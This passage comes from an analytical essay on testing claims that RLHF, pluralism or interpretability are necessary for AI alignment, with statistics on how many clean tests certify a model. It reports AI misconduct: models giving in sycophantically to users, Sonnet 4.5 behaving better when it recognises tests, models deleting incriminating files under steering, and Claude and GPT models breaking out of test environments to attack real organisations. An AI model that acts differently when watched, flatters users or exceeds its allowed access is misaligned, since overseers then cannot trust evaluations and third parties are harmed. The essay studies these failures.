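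Mishra also claims that any system built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This goes further than the theorems, which prove only that no rule works for every possible set of preferences. A system's actual users may agree enough to avoid the problem. If they don't, the theorems show that some fairness condition fails, but not that anyone is harmed, so they can support the definitional claim but not the causal one. Mishra proposes a family of models, each aligned with a narrower group, which would give users a choice of values even if no single model was pluralistic.

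### Whether RLHF narrows a model's opinions

There is good reason to expect that RLHF makes models less distributional. Suppose a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the model originally gives each equally often. Training rewards the model for preferred answers but penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour, and β is the strength of that penalty. If training reaches its optimum, the odds of A over B become

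(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If 55% of raters prefer answer A, the model gives A 88% of the time when β is 0.1 and practically always when β is 0.01.

Most measurements show that models match human opinion less closely after alignment training. When Sorensen and colleagues compared models' survey answers with those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany, every model they tested was further from the human answers after alignment training than before it. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three base models and their post-trained versions answer 59 questions about economics as if they were people being interviewed. About 26% of the base Qwen model's answers would have had to change to match a real survey, compared with 46% for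 the post-trained version. But post-trained models were generally better at estimating the survey results when asked for them directly, so they could often describe the range of opinion more accurately even though their own answers covered less of it.

Overton pluralism can instead increase after alignment training. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked versions of Llama 2 several hundred contested questions. The base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat version was much more likely to present both sides. They found that alignment training had mainly removed unhelpful material and combined the rest into longer answers.

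These studies compare finished models, which differ in many ways. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, ran a controlled experiment on steerability. They trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, and tested them at intervals. The models soon took the trained side by default, even on topics left out of training. With more training they also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to it. Training them only to identify which answer belonged to which side restored much of the lost steerability and left the default mostly unchanged.

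These studies are strong evidence that one-sided training can reduce steerable pluralism. They are hardly any evidence that alignment needs pluralism, because they all measure pluralism without testing whether reducing it causes alignment to fail.

A few results do involve an independent outcome. *Diverse Preference Learning* argues that models with less varied output may struggle with hard problems that take several attempts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on reasoning problems makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts. That is a real loss, but trying several ways to solve an equation has little to do with respecting several values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) is more relevant. It scored how well models followed the values behind organisations' decisions,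 and in one domain models with very different scores were about equally accurate. The paper presents this as a reason to measure values as well as accuracy. The result is also weak evidence against the causal claim, at least where accuracy is the outcome.

### Two models under pressure

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, from May 2026, comes closest to testing pluralism in conversation. It uses 198 short conversations, written for the study, in which a user makes a claim and then insists on it without giving a new reason. In one, the user calls mandatory voting authoritarianism, asks the model to agree, and then tells it to stop presenting both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received all 198 conversations, and a 2024 version of GPT-4o received 100 of them. Three independent coders judged the replies.

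| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view under pressure | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Revisions made for a good reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Average pluralism score (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The researchers scored each reply on whether it acknowledged that its view was partial, named the disagreement, and either held its position with reasons or changed it for a good reason. They multiplied the three scores, so a reply that missed any one of these scored zero. Averaging them instead raised Claude's score to 0.34, so the exact figure depends a lot on the formula.

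The models clearly gave in too easily. But in a third of the conversations the user was broadly right, and moving towards a correct view isn't always a fault. The coders also had to count a revision as giving in whenever the reason for it was unclear, which lowered the scores. The researchers call the study illustrative.

The study doesn't adequately test whether pluralism is necessary. It had no pluralistically trained model for comparison, so it can't show that pluralism would have helped. Its score also rewards pluralism directly, so a model without it was bound to do badly. The conversations could support a better test. In one, a user wants to stop taking prescribed blood-pressure medication after feeling fine for two months. Whether the model ends up endorsing this can be scored separately from pluralism, and a model with only one set of values could pass by firmly telling the user to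 see a doctor.

### A floor first, and pluralism above it

Kazeev and Phan would expect such a model to pass. They blame sycophancy on training for approval, and propose the fixed floor described earlier as the remedy. Under that floor, the model aims for competence but may not sacrifice accuracy, honesty or lawfulness to achieve it. It may not lie, however much good the lie might do, and it refuses if no answer satisfies all the constraints. They worry that a model adapted to local values in a corrupt country would help its users manage bribes.

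Kazeev and Phan disagree with Sorensen and colleagues mainly about whether the safety floor or pluralism comes first. Both would exclude unsafe answers and refuse to steer a model towards hate speech, and both allow a good deal of pluralism above that floor. A successful system of Kazeev and Phan's therefore wouldn't refute the claim that alignment needs pluralism, because only a successful system with the floor and no pluralism above it could.

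Their own case is no better tested. Much of it rests on history and social science, such as accounts of how corrupt institutions keep societies poor, rather than on models trained both ways. They do offer both sides a useful set of outcomes that researchers can check without asking whether people approve, such as how accurate a model's forecasts are.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes a different minimum standard, that a model be consistent. None of nine leading models was consistent across three simulated jobs, and rewording a dilemma could change how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. Most of the paper's measures would suit an experiment on pluralism, but one penalises a model for choosing each option about half the time, which is what a distributional model should do when the population is evenly divided. Using that measure would bias the experiment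 against pluralism.

### The missing experiment

To test the causal claim, researchers could start with one base model and collect ratings from people in, say, six groups with clearly different values. They would train every copy to respect the same floor and then use the same ratings in different ways:

- *Single target*: one reward model learns from all the ratings pooled together.
- *Overton*: the model earns reward for covering the reasonable views in one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even a small model can learn this.
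- *Steerable*: the model learns to answer from whichever group's perspective the prompt specifies.
- *Distributional*: the model maximises reward while keeping the share of answers that express each view close to a chosen target. Dierking and colleagues have built a method for this.

Each version should get several training runs and equal effort in tuning its settings. The researchers then have to check, on new questions, that the single-target model lacks the form of pluralism at issue. It may still have it, because Dierking and colleagues' models were highly steerable before any one-sided training. If the single-target model can still take any perspective on request, its success doesn't test whether alignment needs steerability.

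The experiment could measure how often each model makes serious errors in conversations where users from each group ask for help and then push back. Before training starts, experts would write down what counts as a serious error in each conversation, such as telling the blood-pressure patient that stopping is safe, or helping to forge an invoice. An answer could earn full marks whether it took one side or presented three views, as long as it didn't contain the error. The judges wouldn't know which model wrote each answer.

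Someone who believes the causal claim could then predict, for example, that every single-target model will make serious errors in more than 2% of conversations with at least one group. One such model would refute the prediction if its error rate was reliably below 2% for all six groups and a second team confirmed the result. If the true rate was 1% in every group, researchers would need about 1,700 independent conversations per group for an 80% chance of showing that all six rates were below 2%.

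That refutation doesn't need the pluralistic models, but they help to interpret the other possible results. If the single-target model passed and a pluralistic one made fewer errors, pluralism would be useful but not necessary. If only the pluralistic models passed, the causal claim would have survived a serious test, though a better single-target recipe might still refute it. If every model failed, the cause would probably be something they shared, such as the base model or the floor training.

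Some defenders of pluralism would object that serious errors are the wrong outcome to measure, because they expect the harm to be social, such as growing polarisation. They could make the same kind of prediction about polarisation, but testing it would mean randomly assigning whole communities to different models and following them for months or years.

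## Showing that the counterexample really is aligned

To refute the claim that human feedback, or some other component, is necessary for alignment, someone has to build a system without it and show that the system is aligned. Showing this is hard even for a modest standard of alignment, because ruling out rare failures takes a great many tests and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

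### How many clean tests it takes

Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can reject any failure rate that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

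p ≈ 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, 300 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the model fails less than about 1% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million times takes about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no higher than one in a billion. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or over a million years, before failing, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Debugging would also take too long. Extrapolating from one program's failure record, they estimated that its programmers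 would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

AI developers have one advantage, which is that they can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once, and much faster than people would use it. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to run. A large lab could easily run three million conversations.

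But someone also has to decide whether each conversation contains a failure, and Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. If the checker notices only a share q of the failures, a clean record establishes only that

p ≈ 3 / (q × n)

so a checker that misses half the failures doubles the number of tests required.

A lab might hope to miss only one failure in a million by combining two safeguards that each miss one in a thousand. That rate assumes the safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A lab would therefore have to measure how often its safeguards fail together, which takes about as many tests as measuring the whole system.

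Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a system is likely to keep working if it has already run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no other knowledge of the system, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A system that has worked perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000.

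An observer can be more confident than this only if they already have good reasons to trust the system, such as the track record of the method that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini found that such records seldom justify much confidence. If all n earlier products of a method succeeded, the expected chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1) / (n + 2). So if five models behaved well, the sixth would have about an 86% chance (6/7) of doing so, and only if it resembles the others.

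All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini said that test cases must be statistically representative of how the software will be used, and that tests in one environment can't predict reliability in another. An AI model might also behave better because it has detected a test, which the software they had in mind didn't do.

### When the model recognises the test

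Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. The best-documented case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports a test on 100 synthetic honeypots, scenarios in which the model works as an agent and could do something wrong for its own benefit. Sonnet 4.5 took a misaligned action in none of them, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 did so in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 remarked more than 80% of the time that the situation looked like a test.

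Outside testers saw the same behavior. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to testing 58% of the time, up from 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 never engaged in strategic deception on Apollo's tasks, but Apollo couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness was partly responsible. But when AISI directly asked Sonnet 4.5 to tell tests from real use, it did no better than earlier models. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the ability was there from early in fine-tuning and that further training made the model attend to it more.

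To find out how much the awareness mattered, Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent it. They compared an early version of the model with the final one and found that features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text had become more active on the honeypots. They got other directions by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario." While the model worked through the scenarios, they pushed its activations the opposite way along each of the 14 directions they had found, making it more likely to treat the scenarios as real.

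| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions normally | Misaligned actions with awareness inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic honeypots** (100) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| **Research sabotage** (50) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| **Financial crimes** | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, pushing along any of the directions made the model talk less about being tested, and most directions produced misaligned actions either 1% to 5% of the time or not at all. Pushing along ten random features produced no misaligned actions, which is evidence that the researchers hadn't simply damaged the model.

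Evaluation awareness therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. The 8–9% figure is the worst result from 14 directions, so chance probably inflated it a little. With 100 scenarios, it is also too close to Sonnet 4's 11% to show that the steered model behaved better. However, the comparison puts Sonnet 4.5 at a disadvantage, because Sonnet 4's awareness was not inhibited. The gap was much wider on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time.

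Anthropic concedes that the directions might also represent something other than test awareness, such as ethical behaviour. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them when Anthropic inhibited its awareness. This suggests a model can recognise a test silently, so counting its remarks about tests underestimates its awareness. However, the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it aloud, which was unusual for natural misbehaviour and might mean that the intervention had impaired its thinking.

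Evaluation awareness also reduces what a clean record can establish. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share a of them. Only the other (1 − a) × n tests say anything about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − a) × n)

Fewer than 20 of the 100 honeypot responses made no mention of testing. Even with 20 such responses and no misbehaviour, a failure rate as high as 14% is still possible. In the research sabotage scenarios every response mentioned testing, so the lack of sabotage there puts no upper limit on how often the model would misbehave when it doesn't suspect a test. The financial crimes scenarios are much better evidence that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour was genuine, because the model seldom mentioned a test and its rate of misbehaviour stayed at zero whatever the researchers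 inhibited.

Refusals can shrink a test in the same way. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed instances of sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part. Refusing a task isn't sabotage, but it doesn't show that the model would have done the work honestly.

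There is a good case that Sonnet 4.5 really had improved. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also did better in tests it could not tell apart from ordinary use. Anthropic also had another model monitor about 10% of Sonnet 4.5's actions in its staff's everyday coding, and found no more concerning behaviour than with earlier models.

Making the tests more realistic helps somewhat. When Anthropic had a second model reject implausible messages from its automated tester, evaluation awareness fell by about a quarter and misaligned behaviour rose by about 5%. But for the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to publish full results on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. It didn't trust them to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic reported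 that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on testing even more often and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though the company had found only modest effects on behaviour.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

More tests of the same kind may not solve this problem. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that they can't under three assumptions:

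1. The evaluator observes the model only in a finite set of interactions.
2. Among the possible models are some that can adjust their behaviour to cues about whether they are in a test.
3. At least two possible models behave identically throughout the evaluated interactions but differently elsewhere.

The probability of any test record depends on how the evaluator behaves, which cues the model receives, and how the model responds in the evaluated interactions. The two models in the third assumption respond identically in those interactions, so they produce every possible record with the same probability. Therefore, no rule for reading the records can distinguish the two models, however often the evaluator repeats the tests.

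Someone who believes that a component is necessary can use this result against any counterexample, since an aligned model and one that only behaves well in tests might produce the same records. But the result depends mostly on the third assumption, because nobody can distinguish two models by looking if they are identical wherever anyone looks. The theorem also doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a model that only behaves well in tests. Santos-Grueiro accordingly calls the result conditional and says that behavioural tests remain informative.

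The theorem is also consistent with the rule of three. Suppose testers draw interactions at random from real use, and the model can't tell which ones they are recording. A model that misbehaves in one interaction in a thousand will probably do so at least once in 3,000, so finding no failures in 3,000 interactions is still good evidence that failures are rare.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change between testing and use. Let R record whether the model is in a test or in real use, with equal probability, and let Z stand for everything the model observes. If V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action, then

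V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

where I(Z; R), the mutual information, measures how much the observations reveal about the setting.

Suppose a perfect guesser could use the cues to tell tests from real use 60% of the time. The cues then carry about 0.02 nats of information, and the model's failure rate could differ between tests and real use by up to 20 percentage points. We could guarantee a difference of at most one point only if a perfect guesser were right at most 50.5% of the time. A lab could look for such cues by training a classifier to tell test transcripts from real ones. If the classifier succeeds, the tests are unrealistic, but even if it fails, they may still contain cues that a better classifier, or the model itself, would detect.

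### Behaviour outside the test

Real incidents provide a check on alignment that doesn't depend on designing a convincing scenario. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Nine days before the July report, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

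In its September assessment of the four cases, Anthropic explained that the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, and that their instructions described a simulation with no internet access but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

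The worry about Sonnet 4.5 was that a model may behave unusually well when it recognises a test. These incidents raise the opposite worry, that a model may do things it would otherwise avoid when it mistakes a real situation for a test. Anthropic had suggested in the system card that earlier models might have recognised some tests as fiction and played along. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look worse than it is as well as better, so a failure in an artificial scenario isn't conclusive evidence against a counterexample system either.

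The AISI incident is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the testers had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026) reported that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had also behaved in unsanctioned ways.

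AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, describes replays of the scenario under different conditions. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model about attacking in a separate conversation, it often said that attacking would be harmful. So a lab that relied on such questions to certify a model could be badly misled. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so their improvement is as hard to interpret as Sonnet 4.5's.

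One confirmed incident disqualifies a model under the strict standard, but finding few or no incidents is weak evidence of alignment unless investigators would have found any that occurred. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's automated search of 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident, and that a wider search of 481 million found no others.

These numbers also don't give a clear failure rate. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The narrower search covered transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access during a cybersecurity test, whereas most of the 481 million may have offered no comparable opportunity to do harm. Someone defending a counterexample should therefore count only the occasions when the model could have failed in the relevant way.

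### If only interpretability can certify success

Looking inside the model is an obvious way to supplement behavioural evidence, and Anthropic learned something about Sonnet 4.5 this way that the scores alone had not shown. But it seems to create a circular problem for anyone trying to refute the claim that alignment needs interpretability. Suppose a lab trains a model without interpretability and the model passes every behavioural test. A defender of the claim replies that nobody can trust those results without looking inside. If the lab then looks inside and finds nothing wrong, the defender can say that the lab used interpretability after all.

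The lab can avoid this problem by using interpretability only to assess the finished model, just as a baker who made a loaf without a thermometer can use one to check that it has baked through. If the assessment confirmed that the model was aligned, it would refute the claim that interpretability is necessary to produce alignment, but not the claim that interpretability is necessary to verify alignment. Similarly, a lab that trained a model without human feedback can use human judges in the final test.

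The assessment must not influence which model the lab presents. If the lab examines 20 models and keeps the one whose internals look best, interpretability has become part of how it produced that model. Selection also makes mistakes more likely. If all 20 models are misaligned and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The lab should therefore choose the model first and publish the result whatever it is. Developers rarely work like this, because they reasonably want to fix what they find. Anthropic, for example, tested Sonnet 4.5 throughout its fine-tuning.

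Examining a model's internals could also give the wrong answer. Santos-Grueiro suggests that internal evidence might distinguish models that behave identically in tests, but says nobody has yet shown how to tell whether an internal feature reflects robust alignment or only good behaviour under certain conditions.

The other way to avoid this problem is to test a black-box assessment on models in which researchers have planted flaws, as in auditing games, and then apply it to the new model. This doesn't require interpretability, because the researchers know from how they trained the test models which ones are flawed.

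To see how much a pass would then be worth, let π be the probability, before the assessment, that the new model is flawed, and let c be the share of flawed models that the assessment catches. If sound models always pass, the probability that a model is flawed even though it passed is

π(1 − c) / (π(1 − c) + 1 − π)

Suppose π is 50%. If an assessment that catches 58% of flaws, like the best black-box tool in AuditBench, finds none, the probability falls to about 30%. If the assessment catches 99%, it falls to about 1%. The planted flaws have to be as hard to find as real ones, so researchers should include some that disappear when the model recognises a test, since behavioural assessments are most likely to miss those.

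### Testing a sample of requirements

Most evaluations check a model against a fixed list of requirements, and developers may have trained the model on very similar ones, as Anthropic had with the synthetic honeypots. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes measuring whether a model's success carries over to requirements it hasn't encountered. The framework is called Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of when performance on sampled examples carries over to new ones.

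In their framework, a requirement consists of a way of scoring how badly the model does, a source of situations in which to score it, and the worst acceptable average score. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive much as people do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions when a hazard appears. The requirements are judged separately because hazards are so much rarer than ordinary driving that a car could improve its overall average while getting worse at avoiding collisions.

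The evaluator draws requirements at random from a large collection and tests the model on fresh situations for each one. The model passes only if its average score is acceptable on every requirement drawn. Let ε be the share of requirements that the evaluator is willing to see violated, γ the margin by which a score must exceed the limit to count as a violation, and δ the accepted risk of passing a model that violates too many. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, with scores between 0 and 1, it is enough to draw

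n = 2 × ln(1/δ) / ε

requirements and to test each one in

k = ln 2 / (2γ²)

situations, rounding both numbers up.

To show with 95% confidence that a model violates at most ε = 1% of requirements by more than 0.05, the evaluator must test 600 requirements in 139 situations each, or 83,400 tests in all. The number of requirements is about 6/ε, twice what the rule of three gives, because 139 situations guarantee only an even chance of exposing each violated requirement.

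That many tests is feasible, but a margin of 0.05 is loose. A model that helped with a forbidden task 4% of the time would not count as violating a requirement never to help with it. Reducing the margin to 0.001 raises the total to about 208 million tests by the general formula. Requirements that tolerate no failures need far fewer tests, because a single failure shows that the model violates them. Testing about 700 situations then gives an even chance of catching a failure rate of one in a thousand, for a total of roughly 420,000 tests.

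Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also show how to estimate the gap between a model's performance on its training requirements and on the whole collection. A large gap would show that the model had mostly learned the requirements it was trained on. They measure the gap as the difference in average squared violation, so large violations count for much more than small ones. In their simplest method, estimating the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 tests. They leave open how many requirements a developer has to train on before a model will do well on new ones.

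These guarantees hold only if the developer fixes the model before the evaluator draws any requirements, and the draws are independent. The collection of requirements also has to represent what people want, which no theorem can ensure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could write the requirements, but they warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model being tested.

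In a dispute about necessity, the collection could replace the sealed list of 500 scenarios. The defender of the claim might predict that every model trained without human feedback violates more than 1% of the requirements by more than 0.05. A model trained without human feedback that passed all 600 requirements would be strong evidence against that prediction.

The defender could still object that the model behaved well only because it recognised the test, a possibility Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't consider. An evaluator can partly answer this by taking situations from real conversations, with users' consent, so that few cues distinguish the test from ordinary use. This should work well for everyday requirements, such as not flattering users or inventing facts. It won't work for testing whether a model would seize control of a company's servers, because opportunities to do so hardly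 ever arise in ordinary use and no responsible lab would create a real one.

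## From existing systems to more capable ones

Many claims that a particular method is necessary for alignment are about systems more capable than any that exist. Someone might accept that developers can align a chatbot without human feedback or interpretability, and still think that aligning a system able to outwit its developers would require both. Nobody can test such a system yet, so applying evidence from today's systems to it requires an assumption about how the two are alike. People who disagree about the claim often disagree mainly about that assumption.

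If every successful system so far has used some component X, people naturally suspect that success requires X and always will. This kind of pattern is the easiest evidence to collect.

### Conditions that are necessary but trivial

The political scientists Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz studied when such a pattern is meaningful, since every successful lab probably also has a coffee machine. *Analysis of necessity*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains their test. A necessary condition X is trivial if it is statistically independent of the outcome Y, meaning that knowing whether a case has X doesn't help us predict whether it has Y. When every success has X, the two are independent only if every failure has X too.

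The chapter's example uses 18 countries that were democracies between the world wars. Democracy survived in eight, all with high literacy, and collapsed in ten, five of which had high literacy. If literacy and survival were unrelated, an association this strong would turn up less than 4% of the time, so literacy isn't a trivial condition. If all ten failed democracies had been highly literate, the eight survivors would have been no evidence that literacy was necessary. Goertz later distinguished triviality from relevance, which depends on how often the condition is present without the outcome. Literacy is only moderately relevant here, since five of the 13 highly literate countries lost their democracies.

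*Realists and Idealists in QCA*, an article about a method for finding combinations of causes, notes that conditions that look necessary in applied studies often turn out to be trivial.

Suppose a researcher draws 50 AI systems at random. Twenty succeeded, and all 20 used X. At 95% confidence, up to about 14% of all successful systems could still lack X (1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14, the calculation behind the rule of three). The 30 failures determine how much more the researcher can learn.

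| | Everyone uses X | Some developers don't use X |
|---|---|---|
| **Successes with X** | 20 | 20 |
| **Successes without X** | 0 | 0 |
| **Failures with X** | 30 | 10 |
| **Failures without X** | 0 | 20 |

The 14% figure is the same in both columns. But if everyone uses X, the researcher doesn't know what happens without it. If some developers don't use it, the researcher has seen 20 systems without X, and all of them failed. That limits the success rate without X to about 14%, compared with 67% for the systems that used it. If X made no difference, the chance that all 20 successes would fall among the 30 systems with X would be less than one in a million. This is excellent evidence that X helps, but it doesn't prove that X is necessary, because even a 5% success rate without X would produce plenty of counterexamples.

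### The empty corner

Human feedback comes in different amounts, and so does success. Dul (2016), in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, introduced a method for data like this. The analyst plots every case, with the amount of X along the bottom and the level of success up the side. If high success requires a lot of X, the upper-left corner of the plot should be empty. The analyst then draws a ceiling line along the edge of the empty area and calculates an effect size

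d = C / S

where C is the area above the ceiling line and S is the area of the whole plot.

Suppose the plot covers models trained on 0 to 100,000 human ratings, with alignment scores from 0 to 100. The best model with no ratings scores 40, and the ceiling rises in a straight line to a score of 100 at 50,000 ratings. The empty corner is a triangle with an area of ½ × 50,000 × 60, or 1.5 million, and the whole plot has an area of 10 million, so d is 0.15. A d from 0.1 to 0.3 is a medium effect by Dul's rough benchmarks.

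The ceiling line also shows the minimum level of the condition that each outcome requires. In this example, a score of 70 requires at least 25,000 ratings, and no score requires more than 50,000. *Data analysis*, a chapter of an online guide to the method, says that analysts could call the condition trivial if most cases already have more of it than any outcome requires.

A corner can also be empty by chance. *A Statistical Significance Test for Necessary Condition Analysis* (2018) proposes checking for this by shuffling the outcomes among the cases many times and counting how often the corner comes out at least as empty. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *NCA FAQs*, analysts should conclude that X is necessary only if the effect is large enough, chance is an unlikely explanation, and they have a theoretical argument for necessity, including a reason why nothing could replace X.

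In *Predicting the Significance of Necessity*, Sorjonen and Melin (2019) tried the significance test on simulated data, where they knew whether X was necessary. When X was neither necessary nor sufficient, the test gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as it should. But when a lot of X was enough to rule out low outcomes, false alarms became more common, although X still wasn't necessary. If X strongly promotes success, more cases have high outcomes, and shuffling is more likely to put one of them in the corner with low X and high outcomes. That corner then looks emptier in the real data than in the shuffled data. This error is particularly bad for alignment research because it makes a very helpful method look necessary.

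Feraco (2026), in *The Bare Necessities of NCA*, objects to the effect size itself. In simulations of two variables with a correlation of about 0.40, the average effect fell from 0.201 with 250 cases to 0.172 with 10,000, because larger samples fill in more of the empty corner of the plot. The scale mattered even more, since giving a simulated questionnaire seven answer options instead of four roughly doubled the average effect, from 0.080 to 0.165, while the underlying relationship stayed the same. Alignment scores probably have the same problem, because they depend so much on how someone wrote and graded the test.

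The method's developers have replied to some of these criticisms. Dul, Vis and Goertz (2018) answered an earlier critic, Alrik Thiem, in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA) Does Exactly What It Should Do* by reanalysing his invented data on 2,232 university applicants. All 264 successful applicants had high test scores, and the method gave an effect size of 1, as it should. This shows that the method can find a real sharp threshold, but Feraco worries that it can also find thresholds that don't exist. Erasmus University Rotterdam points to simulations in which requiring all three kinds of support kept errors low. Sorjonen and Melin doubt that the theoretical requirement adds much protection, because people are good at explaining a pattern once they have seen it.

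The developers and their critics nearly agree on two points. Dul and colleagues concede that the method can't establish causation by itself. Dul (2026) also accepts in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)* that if a sample leaves out cases near the true ceiling, the analyst will draw the line too low and overstate the effect.

### Why AI systems are a poor sample

Leading AI systems are the kind of sample that Dul warns about. The most important case is a system with none of X and the best of everything else, such as computing power, data and staff, but hardly anyone has built one. The companies with the most resources nearly all use human feedback, and most attempts to do without it come from small teams with little money. If these teams' systems do worse, the cause may be the lack of human feedback or of money.

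Developers also copy one another. They read the same papers, hire from the same companies and train new models on text written by old ones. A shared practice may have spread because it was cheap or familiar, without anyone establishing that it was needed. Copying also means that 20 successful systems provide less information than 20 independent ones. If they come from five companies, each with its own standard recipe, the researcher has only five cases. By the same calculation, up to 45% of successful recipes could then lack X, and even that figure assumes the five companies were chosen at random.

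Failures are harder to find than successes because companies seldom release or describe models that turned out badly. Without examples of failures, a researcher can't tell whether X is trivial.

For small samples, Erasmus University Rotterdam recommends starting either with cases that succeeded, to see whether any lacked X, or with cases that lacked X, to see whether any succeeded. If there are no successes without X, AI researchers can try to build one. An empty corner in the data is most useful to them as a guide to which system to build, because one success without X would do more to settle whether X is necessary than any effect size.

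### Forecasts that nobody can check in time

Even a perfect sample of today's AI systems would not include the more capable ones that may be built later. A long-running dispute over AI disaster is partly about whether we can still learn about those systems by studying today's. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, think that a superintelligent system would probably kill everyone. Their critics complain that this theory makes hardly any predictions that people could check beforehand.

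The critics argue that a theory strong enough to justify such confidence about the final outcome should also make new predictions about the years before it. For example, an astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where telescopes will find it next month.

They also appeal to probability theory. If H is the hypothesis of disaster and E is some observation that might be made first, then

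P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

A person's present confidence in H is therefore an average of what it would be after seeing E and after not seeing it. If seeing E would raise their confidence, not seeing it must lower it. If H implies nothing about E, neither result should change their confidence. So people who have become more confident of disaster as AI has advanced must have seen something whose absence would have made them less confident, and the critics want to know what it was.

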